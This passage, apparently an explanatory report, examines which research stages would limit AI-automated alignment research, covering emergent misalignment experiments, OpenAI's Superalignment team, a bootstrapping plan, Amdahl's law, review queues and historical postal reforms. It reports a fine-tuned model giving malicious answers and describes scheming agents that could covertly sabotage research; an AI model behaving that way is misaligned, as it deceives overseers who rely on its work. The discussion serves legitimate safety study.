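# Which stages of research would limit AI-automated alignment research?

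## What would it mean to automate alignment research?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and how to tell whether they do. Automating it would mean having AI agents do a large share of the work, from proposing ideas to analysing results. This appeals to AI companies because they may build systems more capable than any person before human researchers work out on their own how to make such systems safe.

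The word "alignment" names both a property and an activity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it in its glossary as a property, the tendency of an AI system to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Whether these are the intentions of the developer, the user or a whole society depends on the context. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use the word for the activity of creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. They add that the emphasis currently tends to be on behaviour. This is understandable, since researchers can observe a model's behaviour but have to infer its goals.

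Much of alignment research consists of experiments on trained models. For example, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model to write code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

Other researchers build methods for inspecting a model's internals, work known as interpretability. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for the source of the same effect. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal activity into simpler components called features. They found that training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on requests unrelated to coding.

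Other work concerns systems that do not exist yet. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue, based on how alignment research is done, that automating it could produce convincing but wrong assurances of safety. An agent can rerun the insecure-code experiment and get a percentage, but there is no comparable way to grade a conceptual argument, and informed readers may disagree about it.

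### One project through the research cycle

All these kinds of research run in a cycle. Someone chooses a question, builds what the study needs, runs the experiments and analyses the results. People then verify the findings, review them, understand them and decide what to do next, which starts the cycle again. The insecure-code project is small enough to trace through the whole cycle, and Betley and colleagues list who did which part.

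The question arose partly by accident. The group had been studying whether language models can describe habits they picked up in training, and the insecure-code model came from the group's backlog of failed experiments. Jan Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley made the initial finding.

The researchers built the training data by adapting 6,000 coding requests from an earlier study. Each request was paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability and didn't mention it. They also chose eight open-ended test questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. Then they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they continued its training on this narrow set of examples, and asked it the questions. Five people shared the work of making the datasets, training the model, designing the tests and running the experiments.

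The scoring was already automated. A GPT-4o judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers. On the selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

Fine-tuning itself might have caused that gap, so verification meant training comparison models. The researchers trained one on secure code and another to stop refusing harmful requests. For a third comparison, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code outright, for instance for teaching. None of these models became broadly malicious in the same way. The third comparison is the most informative because it changes only the apparent intent behind the code. The team also published its data and code, and other groups found the effect in models from several developers.

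Review took longer. *Nature* received the manuscript on 18 April 2025 and accepted it seven months later, on 19 November, after anonymous reviewers had read it. Other researchers did not wait for the reviews. A first version had been public since February 2025, and when the article appeared in January 2026 it could already cite many follow-up studies. Review also includes supervision, which Owain Evans provided on this project, and a supervisor's time is limited too.

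The researchers chose their next experiments to investigate what nobody could explain. They fine-tuned models on number sequences generated by a model that had been told to be evil. The effect appeared again, most strongly when the test questions were formatted like the training data. They also found it in a base model, which has not been trained further as an assistant. This ruled out the popular idea that some quirk of that later training was the sole cause, but the actual cause remained unknown.

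### Which stages AI agents now do

An AI agent, roughly as Casper and Mindermann define it, is an AI that needs little or no human oversight to plan towards a goal, work through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents. A system that writes a training script, launches the run, detects that it has crashed and repairs the script is an agent, but a chatbot that explains how to fine-tune a model is not.

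Agents have taken over much of the middle of the cycle. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, described this shift at Anthropic, the AI company where he works. At the beginning of 2025, people there wrote most research code by hand. A year later, Claude Code, an agent that runs on the company's Claude models, wrote almost all of it. Claude could also carry out standard workflows mostly by itself, such as sampling answers from a model, evaluating it or fine-tuning it. It did most of the transcript reading and audited other models, with one agent trying to provoke a model into misbehaving and a separate model judging what happened. At the start of the cycle, Claude had passed the alignment team's brainstorming interview, which is not enough to show that it picks good questions.

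In an informal poll, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep these tools. All of this evidence comes from an insider describing his own employer's product, and the poll doesn't measure how much the tools speed up research. Still, the list of tasks is specific, and it covers most of the work five people did in the insecure-code project.

Agents have since gone further on problems where success is measured by an agreed score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they proposed, ran and analysed their own experiments and shared findings with one another. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

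That leaves people to decide which questions are worth pursuing and whether an answer means what it seems to mean. Researchers call the ability to tell in advance which ideas will be worth the work "research taste". Leike thinks taste could become the bottleneck, because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably. He suggests workarounds, such as letting models try many things and filtering the findings afterwards. He also reports that his team spends only a very small fraction of its time on such decisions, so taste would be a small part of the workload today even if it is hard to automate.

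### Where the proposal came from

Leike proposed the idea in 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He called it a minimal viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. The product would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems.

Leike thought that people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment by themselves. They could set the less ambitious goal of building a system about as good at alignment research as the best human experts. The system could still work much faster than those experts and try many more things in parallel. Leike also thought that a shortage of talent was the field's main limit, since it had more promising projects than people to pursue them. Automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money,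 into progress on alignment.

The proposal relies on Leike's claim that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with one, so people could pick the best of a hundred, or even a million, machine-made proposals. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, he gave this as a reason for his optimism and applied it specifically to alignment research. If the claim is false for alignment research, generating more ideas only adds to the backlog for the people who check them. Leike also saw a risk that a system that helps with alignment research might speed up AI development in general even more, because the daily work of alignment research is much like that of other machine-learning research.

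OpenAI made the idea a company goal on 5 July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) announced a team, led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, that was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". This researcher would then use vast amounts of computing power to help align superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. The team had four years, and OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date. To align the automated researcher itself, the team would use AI to help judge work that people find hard to evaluate, search the resulting model's behaviour and internals for problems, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

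OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it. Both leaders had already resigned, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said the team never got close to the promised share of computing power and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to their claims, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

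The team's end shows that an alignment team can run short of computing power well before agents do its research. It did little to test whether alignment research can be automated, an idea Leike continued to pursue at Anthropic.

### The bootstrapping plan

The plan that grew out of these proposals is a form of bootstrapping: each generation of AI helps to align the next. Bowkis and colleagues set it out schematically. Number the generations of agents 0, 1, 2 and so on. Many copies of Agent N, together with human researchers, study how to align Agent N+1. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, a combined judgement from all the evidence, which takes the form of a probability:

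P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

An agent is scheming, as the term is used here, if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that about 95% of the systems given a 95% chance of being safe really are safe. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2.

The whole chain depends on Agent 0 not scheming, because its work supplies the evidence about Agent 1. Each increase in ability must also be small enough for Agent N to do the extra research needed to align Agent N+1. If Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the assessors must estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough, or the next assessment will be worth little. Small doubts about each handover compound, so if each of ten handovers independently had a 95% chance of being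 sound, the chance that all ten were sound would be about 60% (0.95^10).

People's role changes as the chain lengthens. In Bowkis and colleagues' sketch, agents at first improve models against predefined measures, generate test environments and monitor outputs, while people set the direction and put the safety assessment together. Later, the agents propose new lines of research, devise the measures and increasingly write the assessments. People then steer, allocate resources and judge the results, much as a funding body does with its grants, so nearly everything they still do is review or depends on their understanding what they read.

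A scheming agent could sabotage the research on purpose, which is a serious but separate danger. The pace of research would be uncertain even if every agent worked in good faith, and the following chapters assume that they do.

### Verification, review and comprehension

People often say that someone has to "check" what the agents produce, which can mean three activities, any of which can happen without the others. Verification is finding out whether a result is true and whether it supports researchers' claims about it. (Engineers often use the term more narrowly, as Casper and Mindermann do, to mean showing that a system meets its specification.) Review is the process people use to select, assess and approve research with limited staff and hours. Comprehension is people understanding a result well enough to build on it or base decisions on it.

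Emergent misalignment passed verification and peer review at *Nature*. The comparison models ruled out the obvious alternative explanations, and other groups reproduced the effect. But researchers still only partly understand it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the result. The same paper offers a partial explanation, with evidence that general harmfulness is a more stable and efficient solution for a network to learn than harmfulness on one task only. Wang and colleagues also found a persona feature that researchers can look for inside a model. But a developer who wants to know whether a new, innocent-looking training set will have the same effect still has to train a model and find out. Betley and colleagues conclude that the field lacks a mature science able to predict such things.

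Some arguments are also easy to understand but hard to verify. A patient reader can understand the argument of Bowkis and colleagues in an afternoon, but nobody can fully verify a claim about how later generations of agents will err until those agents exist.

Faster agents do not speed up all of these activities equally, so the question is which stage stays slow when the others speed up. Experiments need computing power, and verification often needs more experiments. Review takes time from a limited number of people, and comprehension is limited by how quickly a person can learn something new.

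## How much faster can research get when only some stages speed up?

If AI agents make one stage of research 20 times faster, research as a whole speeds up by much less, because the other stages take as long as before. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, and a formula known as Amdahl's law gives the overall gain. Suppose a stage takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster. The whole then becomes faster by a factor of

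S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Here 1 − f is the share of the original time that the improvement doesn't affect, and f/s is the share that the improved stage still takes. However fast that stage becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted hardware design, gives an example in which writing the design takes 20% of the time. Making that step 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster, and making it instantaneous would raise that to 1.25.

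In research, several stages may speed up by different amounts. For this case, *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) generalises the law. If the stages take shares w1, w2 and so on of the original time, and become s1, s2 and so on times faster, then

S = 1/(w1/s1 + w2/s2 + …)

This is a weighted harmonic mean of the speed-ups, a kind of average that small values dominate.

### A worked example

This table uses an invented division of time for a hypothetical 100-day alignment project. In the third column, agents come up with ideas, build, analyze and write 20 times faster. In the fourth, experiments also run four times faster.

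| Stage | Days before | Days with agents | Days with agents and faster experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Building | 30 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Running experiments | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Analysis and writing | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Checking and review | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Understanding and deciding | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 43 | 28 |
| Overall speed-up | 1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

The agents speed up 60% of the work 20-fold, so the 100-day project finishes 2.3 times faster. Even if that work took no time, the other stages would still take 40 days, which would limit the speed-up to 2.5 times. Faster experiments raise the actual speed-up to 3.6 times. The project then takes 28 days, and the two stages that depend most on people take up 20 of them, compared with a fifth of the original project.

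Speeding up the fast stages further therefore saves little time. In the 43-day version, doubling the agents' speed again would save a day and a half, while doubling the speed of checking and review would save six days.

The result depends heavily on each stage's share of the project's time, which few research groups measure. In the table, checking, review, understanding and deciding take 20 of the original 100 days, so speeding up the other stages could make the project at most 5 times faster. If those four stages took 40 days, the limit would be 2.5 times.

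### Why the law can mislead

Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of work at every stage and that the stages happen one after another. Research is less rigid. For example, other groups were building on the emergent misalignment result while *Nature* was still reviewing it.

People can also reorganise the work. If an agent reruns an analysis and catches the obvious errors before a person looks at it, part of the checking moves into a fast stage. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that this changes the accelerated share of the work. The law still holds, but calculations that use the shares from before the reorganisation will be wrong.

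AI agents can also let a team do more work in the same time. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster computers often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the same ones sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies his argument to AI agents, which could handle more routine problems in the same time even if they did not solve a novel problem any faster. In the invented project, a team could keep its 100-day schedule and let the agents work for the full 60 days that their stages used to take. The agents would do what was once 1,200 days' work. Adding the 40 days of other work gives 1,240 days' worth, or 12.4 times as much as before. But the extra work would all be ideas, code and analysis, with no extra experiments or checking, so whether the total counts as 12.4 times as much research depends on how much that extra work is worth on its own.

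Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily people change the mix of two inputs when one becomes cheaper relative to the other. If the relative cost changes by 1%, the ratio in which people use the inputs changes by about σ%. Inputs with a low σ, such as left and right shoes (Kwa, 2026), are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. Inputs with a high σ, such as butter and margarine, are substitutes, so plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other.

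Using the same f and s as before, and assuming that researchers always put their time where it helps most, the overall speed-up is

S = [f × s^(σ−1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law. When σ is exactly 1, the formula breaks down, but as σ approaches 1 the speed-up approaches s^f. For the invented project, with 60% of the work 20 times faster, σ makes a large difference:

| σ | Overall speed-up | Ceiling if the fast stages took no time |
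|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 6.0 | none |
| 2 (substitutes) | 12.4 | none |

The same agents could make research about twice or twelve times as productive, depending on whether more ideas and code can make up for a shortage of experiments and checking.

Some evidence on σ in research comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), which draws on an earlier study Jones co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study found that research inputs were complements in every field, and its estimate for the median field corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. But it varied the people on a team, not the abilities of the team's machines, so applying the number to AI agents is an extrapolation.

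*AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, illustrates how strong such bottlenecks are. If researchers became infinitely good at half of their tasks and no better at the rest, progress would only double, assuming the effort on each task stayed constant. Even if they moved all their effort to the slow half, the formula above, with σ at 0.5, would give only a factor of four.

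Jones therefore expects the range of tasks that machines can do to matter more than how good they are at each one. In one of his calculations, machines account for a third of research spending at the start and then become infinitely productive. Progress per dollar can then rise by a factor of at most 4 if machines also take over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, and at most 225 if they take over 90%.

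Data from Anthropic suggest that coding and the rest of research are not strict complements. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers wrote eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If research needed code and everything else in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding would only double the pace of research, and researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. They wrote eight times as much, so the extra code presumably had some value. With σ at 1, each researcher's output would be about 2.8 times higher.

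That inference is weak, because people may write code that adds little. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote more lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI, and Kwa calculates that a similar effect at Anthropic would lower the estimate to around 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. Economists have also studied substitution between researchers and computing power, including in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which uses data from four AI companies.

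Over longer periods, the speedup also depends on how soon the slow stages speed up. In a model of the US economy by Jones and Tonetti (this is Charles Jones, a different economist), automation accelerates growth only very gradually, because hard-to-automate tasks hold back the rest. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. A stage that limits alignment research today may therefore stop limiting it once agents can take over that stage.

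### Queues

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes. When a team works on many projects at once, the number it can finish in a week depends on the stage with the least capacity.

Suppose agents produce 30 results a week and people can check 10. The team finishes 10 results a week, just as it would if the agents produced only 10, and the backlog grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, the backlog holds 200 results, and if people check them in order, a new result waits 20 weeks. After a year, the backlog is 1,040 and the wait is two years.

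The other 20 are useful only if someone can pick out the most promising results without checking them all in full. Leike's hope that people could choose the best of a hundred machine-made proposals depends on this too. The team could also halve the time it spends on each check, which would double the number it can check but might let more errors through.

Waiting times become a problem even before the agents outpace the checkers. Results don't arrive at regular intervals, and some take much longer to check than others. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random checking times, a result spends on average

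W = 1/(μ − λ)

weeks between its arrival and the end of its check, where μ is the number of results the team can check in a week and λ is the number that arrive. For a team that can check 10 a week:

| Results arriving per week | Average weeks until checked |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 10 |

Going from 9.5 results a week to 9.9 adds only two results every five weeks but makes the average time five times as long. This happens because checkers who run out of results in a quiet week can't use those idle hours later, when several difficult results arrive together. The busier they are on average, the longer they need to recover from each rush. If results arrived at perfectly even intervals and every check took the same time, no queue would form until arrivals exceeded capacity. Real teams fall somewhere between these two cases.

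Errors also add to the load. Suppose eight new results arrive each week, and one check in five finds an error, so the result has to be repaired and checked again. The team then has to do 8/(1 − 0.2) = 10 checks a week, which is all it can manage. Agents that make fewer mistakes could help this team more than agents that work faster.

### Serial and parallel work

A developer can get more research out of AI agents by making each agent faster or by running more of them. Running more agents helps only if they can divide up the work. Work is parallel if many people or agents can do parts of it at the same time, and serial if each step has to wait for the result of the one before.

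Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes gains equivalent to everyone at a company working X times faster from gains equivalent to the company having X times as many people with similar skills. The post describes the second as much less useful. Economists often represent this by applying an exponent below 1 to the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses three quarters, so ten times as many researchers would do about 5.6 times as much work (10^0.75), and a hundred times as many would do about 32 times as much. The exponent may also fall as the workforce grows, because a growing workforce could take on the most easily divided tasks first.

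Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, has argued that alignment research is especially hard to speed up by adding researchers. He says they don't "stack", meaning that a team of highly skilled researchers four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. Someone with the vision to open up a promising direction usually starts a new one, which does little to speed up anyone else's. Assistants and the occasional like-minded colleague might make such a person twice as fast. Soares had tried several times to get capable research leaders to work in the same direction, without success. He thought this was a normal and even healthy way for a field to develop, but worrying if time is short. If every direction would take 30 years to succeed, adding more directions would not bring the first success any closer.

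In *a note about differential technological development*, Soares gives a simplified example in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that can't be divided further, so the whole task takes at least 25 years however many people work on it. Soares regards observing the behaviour of current systems as the most parallel kind of alignment work, and theory that needs the right concepts as the most serial. Such theory might have to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with the previous generation's half-finished ideas.

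Several readers objected to the 30-year example because nobody knows in advance how long a direction will take. If each direction takes 30 years on average, with the same chance of success every year, then ten independent directions would produce a first success after three years on average, which is as good as perfect stacking. But this assumes that a direction could succeed almost immediately. If every direction needed at least 20 years, followed by a random wait averaging ten, then the first success from ten directions would still take 21 years on average, because adding directions shortens only the random wait.

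Other readers thought that researchers help each other more than Soares allows, since even failed directions can show newcomers which dead ends to avoid. Replies to the note pointed out that its examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering divides more easily, as the rapid technological progress of wartime suggests. A counter-reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, though many engineers could help build a solution once someone has worked out what it would involve. Suggestions in a separate discussion, *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, included giving theorists assistants and expert tutors, or funding a hundred or more small teams and expecting about 1% to succeed. Tutors might shorten a serial piece of work, while funding many teams is another way to raise the chance that someone happens to choose a direction that works.

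All of this rests on impressions of a small field and on analogies with mathematics and physics, so it cannot settle how much alignment research is serial. Running a million copies of an agent would not shorten Soares's 25-year pieces of serial work, but an agent that could do one of them ten times faster than a person would finish in two and a half years. The gain depends on whether agents can do that kind of theoretical work and whether people have to follow each step before the next one starts.

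Experiments can be serial too. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) notes that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments in parallel, but the steps within a training run still have to happen in order. Only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. Researchers also need to avoid duplicating each other's work and to combine what they find. Agents may be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and immediately share code and experiment logs. But copies also tend to have the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

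### Finding the limiting stage

We can test whether a stage is limiting by adding capacity to it and seeing whether total output rises. In the queue example, hiring enough people to check 15 results a week would raise the number of finished results from 10 to 15, while tripling the number of agents would only lengthen the backlog. The measure of output matters because lines of code or draft papers would increase with the number of agents even if nobody checked or used them.

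Several stages can limit a project at once, to different degrees. In the 43-day version of the invented project, experiments take 47% of the time, checking and review 28%, and understanding and deciding 19%. A small increase in a stage's speed speeds up the project in proportion to that stage's share of the time, so making experiments 1% faster would make the project about 0.47% faster. The limiting stage can also change with conditions. If the team in the queue example could check 30 results a week, the agents would become the limit again.

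To estimate how strong bottlenecks are, Jones recommends essentially this test, in which one varies the inputs to research and observes the output. He also offers an informal version, which is to look at tasks that machines have already made vastly faster. His computer takes a minute to do the calculations for a large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand. Yet progress in economics has not sped up by nearly as much. This suggests that something other than calculation now limits economics, but it does not prove it, because progress in economics is hard to measure and we cannot compare it with how the field would have advanced without computers.

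An experiment would be more convincing. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. The point at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work would show how far that problem can be divided. Such an experiment is harder to run on human researchers, since few institutions would double the reviewers or computers in only some laboratories, chosen at random. But a postal reform or a new computer network can make one stage of research easier for some scientists before others, so historians and economists can compare what the two groups went on to produce.

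## What did print and cheaper post do for science?

When Britain cut the price of long-distance letters in 1840, its scientists began to cite distant colleagues more often. Inventors in the towns that gained most from the cut probably took out somewhat more patents, but it is much harder to tell whether scientists also made more discoveries. Print and the post both made it cheaper to exchange ideas, but most economic studies of them measure that exchange better than the science that came out of it.

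Most of these studies are quasi-experiments, which use a change outside the subjects' control, such as a postal reform, in place of random assignment.

### The Penny Post

Before 1840, the price of a British letter depended on how far it travelled along the post roads and how many sheets it contained, and the recipient usually paid. A single sheet cost 4 pence for a journey of up to 15 miles and 9 pence for one of 80 to 120 miles. Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022) calculate in *A Penny for Your Thoughts* that a three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh cost 39½ pence, or 10–20% of a professor's daily wage.

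The reformer Rowland Hill campaigned for a single low rate. From 10 January 1840, the Post Office carried any letter of up to half an ounce anywhere in the country for a penny. The letter to Edinburgh now cost 2 pence. The number of letters doubled within a year, from 73 million to 151 million, and reached 312 million by 1850.

Scientists depended on the post because they had few other ways to communicate over long distances. The telegraph arrived in 1844 but at first served only as a signalling system for the railways. More than 4,900 letters survive from the physicist Michael Faraday's correspondence. Cheap post could also help with experiments. John Henslow, Charles Darwin's mentor, circulated 100 copies of instructions for an agricultural experiment as part of a scheme for Suffolk farmers. He wrote that he could never have kept up the resulting correspondence without the penny rate.

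### Difference-in-differences

Other things were changing around 1840, including the spread of the railways, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of the reform on science. Hanlon and colleagues instead used the old price list to compare towns by how much the postage between them fell. Letters between nearby towns became a few pence cheaper, while letters between distant towns became much cheaper. If postage mattered, citations between distant towns should have increased more.

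This method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in a group that got a technology and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that had not yet got it or, as in this case, got less of it. Suppose that scientists in two distant towns cited each other 10 times in the 1830s and 18 times in the 1840s, while scientists in two nearby towns did so 20 times and then 24 times. The distant pair gained 8 citations, but the nearby pair suggests that 4 of them would have come anyway. The estimated effect of the reform is

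(18 − 10) − (24 − 20) = 4

The subtraction gives the right answer only if both pairs would have changed in the same way without the reform, an assumption economists call parallel trends. "The same way" could mean by the same number of citations or by the same percentage. The nearby pair grew by 20%. If the distant pair would also have grown by 20% without the reform, it would have reached 12 citations, and the effect of the reform would be 6. Hanlon and colleagues use a model that compares proportional changes, as this second calculation does.

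### Who cited whom

The team collected all 443 articles published between 1830 and 1849 in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, Britain's leading scientific journal. Authors then cited people rather than publications, and usually gave only a surname in capitals, so the team had to work out who each person was and where they lived. This left 1,251 citations from authors in Great Britain to living scientists who were also in Great Britain. The team then used maps of the post roads and a list of 618 post offices to calculate what a letter between each pair of towns had cost before the reform.

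In simplified form, their model is

log(expected citations) = β × log(old postage) × After + ξ + γ + ψ

The model predicts how often authors in one town cite scientists in another over a decade. "After" is 1 for the 1840s and 0 for the 1830s. The last three terms are fixed effects, which are separate constants that absorb whatever a set of observations has in common:

- ξ absorbs how much the authors in each town cited anyone in that decade, so a town cannot affect the result just by publishing more articles.
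- γ absorbs how often anyone cited the scientists in each town in that decade, which might rise if a famous chemist moved there.
- ψ absorbs everything permanent about a pair of towns, including the distance between them.

What remains for β to measure is whether citations grew more between towns where postage had been higher.

With all three sets of fixed effects, β is between 0.9 and 1.2, so a pair of towns whose postage had been 10% higher before the reform gained roughly 9–12% more citations after it. The best-known figure, 70%, comes from a version of the model without ψ, which can also estimate how much postage mattered before the reform. In the 1830s, pairs with 1% higher postage had about 1.2% fewer citations. In the 1840s, that gap was 0.83 percentage points smaller. The reform therefore removed about 70% (0.83/1.2) of the fall in citations that went with distance-based postage.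 This does not mean that citations rose by 70%.

The 70% is a rough estimate. Most pairs of towns had no citations between them, and the main version of the model, with all three fixed effects, uses only 345 observations. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.83 runs from about 0.17 to 1.5, so the true share could be far below 70%, or the reform could have removed the whole penalty. The model also groups the years into two decades, so it cannot show whether citations between distant towns were already growing faster before 1840.

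The reform made it cheaper to find out what other scientists were doing and to discuss it with them, which helps most when choosing a question and planning a study. Hanlon and colleagues expected more distant citations because authors would hear about more distant work and because longer exchanges of letters would help them develop new ideas. Citations can't separate these two effects. They also can't show whether scientists did more research, because ξ deliberately removes any change in a town's total output. The team considered testing for that change separately, but the journal published too few articles, only about 22 a year.

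### More patents

Patents are more numerous than articles, and they record something people made with their ideas. The team located 7,172 patents from England and Wales over the same 20 years. Each patent belongs to one town, not to a pair, so the researchers needed a measure of how much the reform had helped each town. They constructed an index called letter market access (LMA), which adds up a town's opportunities to write to all other towns:

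LMA = Σ A × d^(−γ) × c^(−η)

For each other town, A is how much correspondence it attracts, based on its population and access to markets, d is the cost of travelling there, and c is the cost of sending a letter there. The exponents γ and η measure how strongly travel costs and postage, respectively, reduce correspondence. This γ is unrelated to the fixed effect above.

To estimate η, the researchers used records of letters sent to London in one week of 1838. Postage then rose in steps with distance, so a letter from a town just beyond a threshold cost a penny more than one from a town just inside it. Comparing such towns suggested that 1% higher postage meant about 1.5% fewer letters. The researchers then set c to one penny everywhere and calculated how much each town's index rose.

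Towns that gained more went on to produce more patents. Hanlon and colleagues report that a gain one standard deviation larger raised the average number of patents per town by 2.2–3.3%. But they seem to have read their model's coefficients, 0.075 and 0.114, as numbers of patents. They used a Poisson model, in which such coefficients normally mean increases of about 8% and 12%.

On either reading, the evidence is fairly weak. The preferred estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and the effect is not significant without controls for population, market access and distance from London. Other ways of calculating the index give larger effects. The analysis leaves out London, which produced far more patents than any other place. It also misses unpatented inventions, of which there were probably many, since a patent cost at least four times the average annual output per person.

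Every town got the penny rate, so this comparison can show only that some towns gained more than others, not how much the reform increased invention nationwide. Clancy, who writes a running review of research on innovation, concludes from this study and similar ones that easier communication especially benefits places far from the centres of invention. Those places could benefit even if the national total rose very little.

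### Access and reliability

Access to the post was an obstacle to writing letters, as well as price, because the English postal network was closed to the public until 1635. *The Rise of the Knowledge Economy* (Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2026) studies how its opening affected the Republic of Letters, the community of scholars across Europe who exchanged ideas by letter. The data cover England and Wales from 1570 to 1769 and include about 56,000 letters by roughly 9,000 people.

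Using difference-in-differences, the study finds that correspondence increased substantially after the reform, including between scholars and professionals. It also classifies about 30,000 letters by topic and finds that the reform had a sizeable effect on communication about useful knowledge. Biographical data suggest that innovation increased too. The reform gave people access to the post, and the study's most directly measured outcome is the letters themselves. More letters about useful knowledge could mean that people discovered more, or that they wrote more about what they already knew.

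In the United States, the problem was reliability. Politicians gave post office jobs to their supporters, and an incoming postmaster in New York once found bags of undelivered mail scattered around the building. An 1883 law introduced competitive exams for postal workers in 23 large cities and protected them from being fired for political reasons. In 1893, a presidential order extended these rules to 556 more cities.

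Aneja and Xu (2022), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, use this gradual expansion to study 2,730 cities between 1875 and 1905. Around each reform date, they compare cities that had just changed their rules with those that had not yet done so or never did, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Delivery errors fell by 11% in the reformed cities. Railway mail staff recorded the errors, so post offices could not improve their figures by leaving mistakes out.

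Patenting also rose in the reformed cities, though more slowly. When both cities in a pair had reformed post offices, the chance that they shared a patent in a given year was 3.2 percentage points higher. More of the patents named a business as an owner, but patents did not list more co-inventors, so the new connections may have been mainly between inventors and companies rather than between research collaborators.

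Aneja and Xu find no clear difference in trends before the reform, and their results hold when they compare cities of similar size. These checks matter because large cities got the reform first, which could make the comparison unfair. The reason for the increase in patents is less clear. A better post office could carry ideas between inventors, but it could also help inventors reach customers or send their applications to Washington. Aneja and Xu did not measure scientific research.

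### Joining the Republic of Letters

A scholarly network might matter even where the post stays the same. In *The Republic of Letters and the Rise of the West*, Melillo, Pascali and colleagues (2026) divide Europe into 1,453 squares and use 81,765 letters written between 1600 and 1850 to trace when each square joined the network. They count the inventors and the applied scientists, such as engineers and cartographers, in each square.

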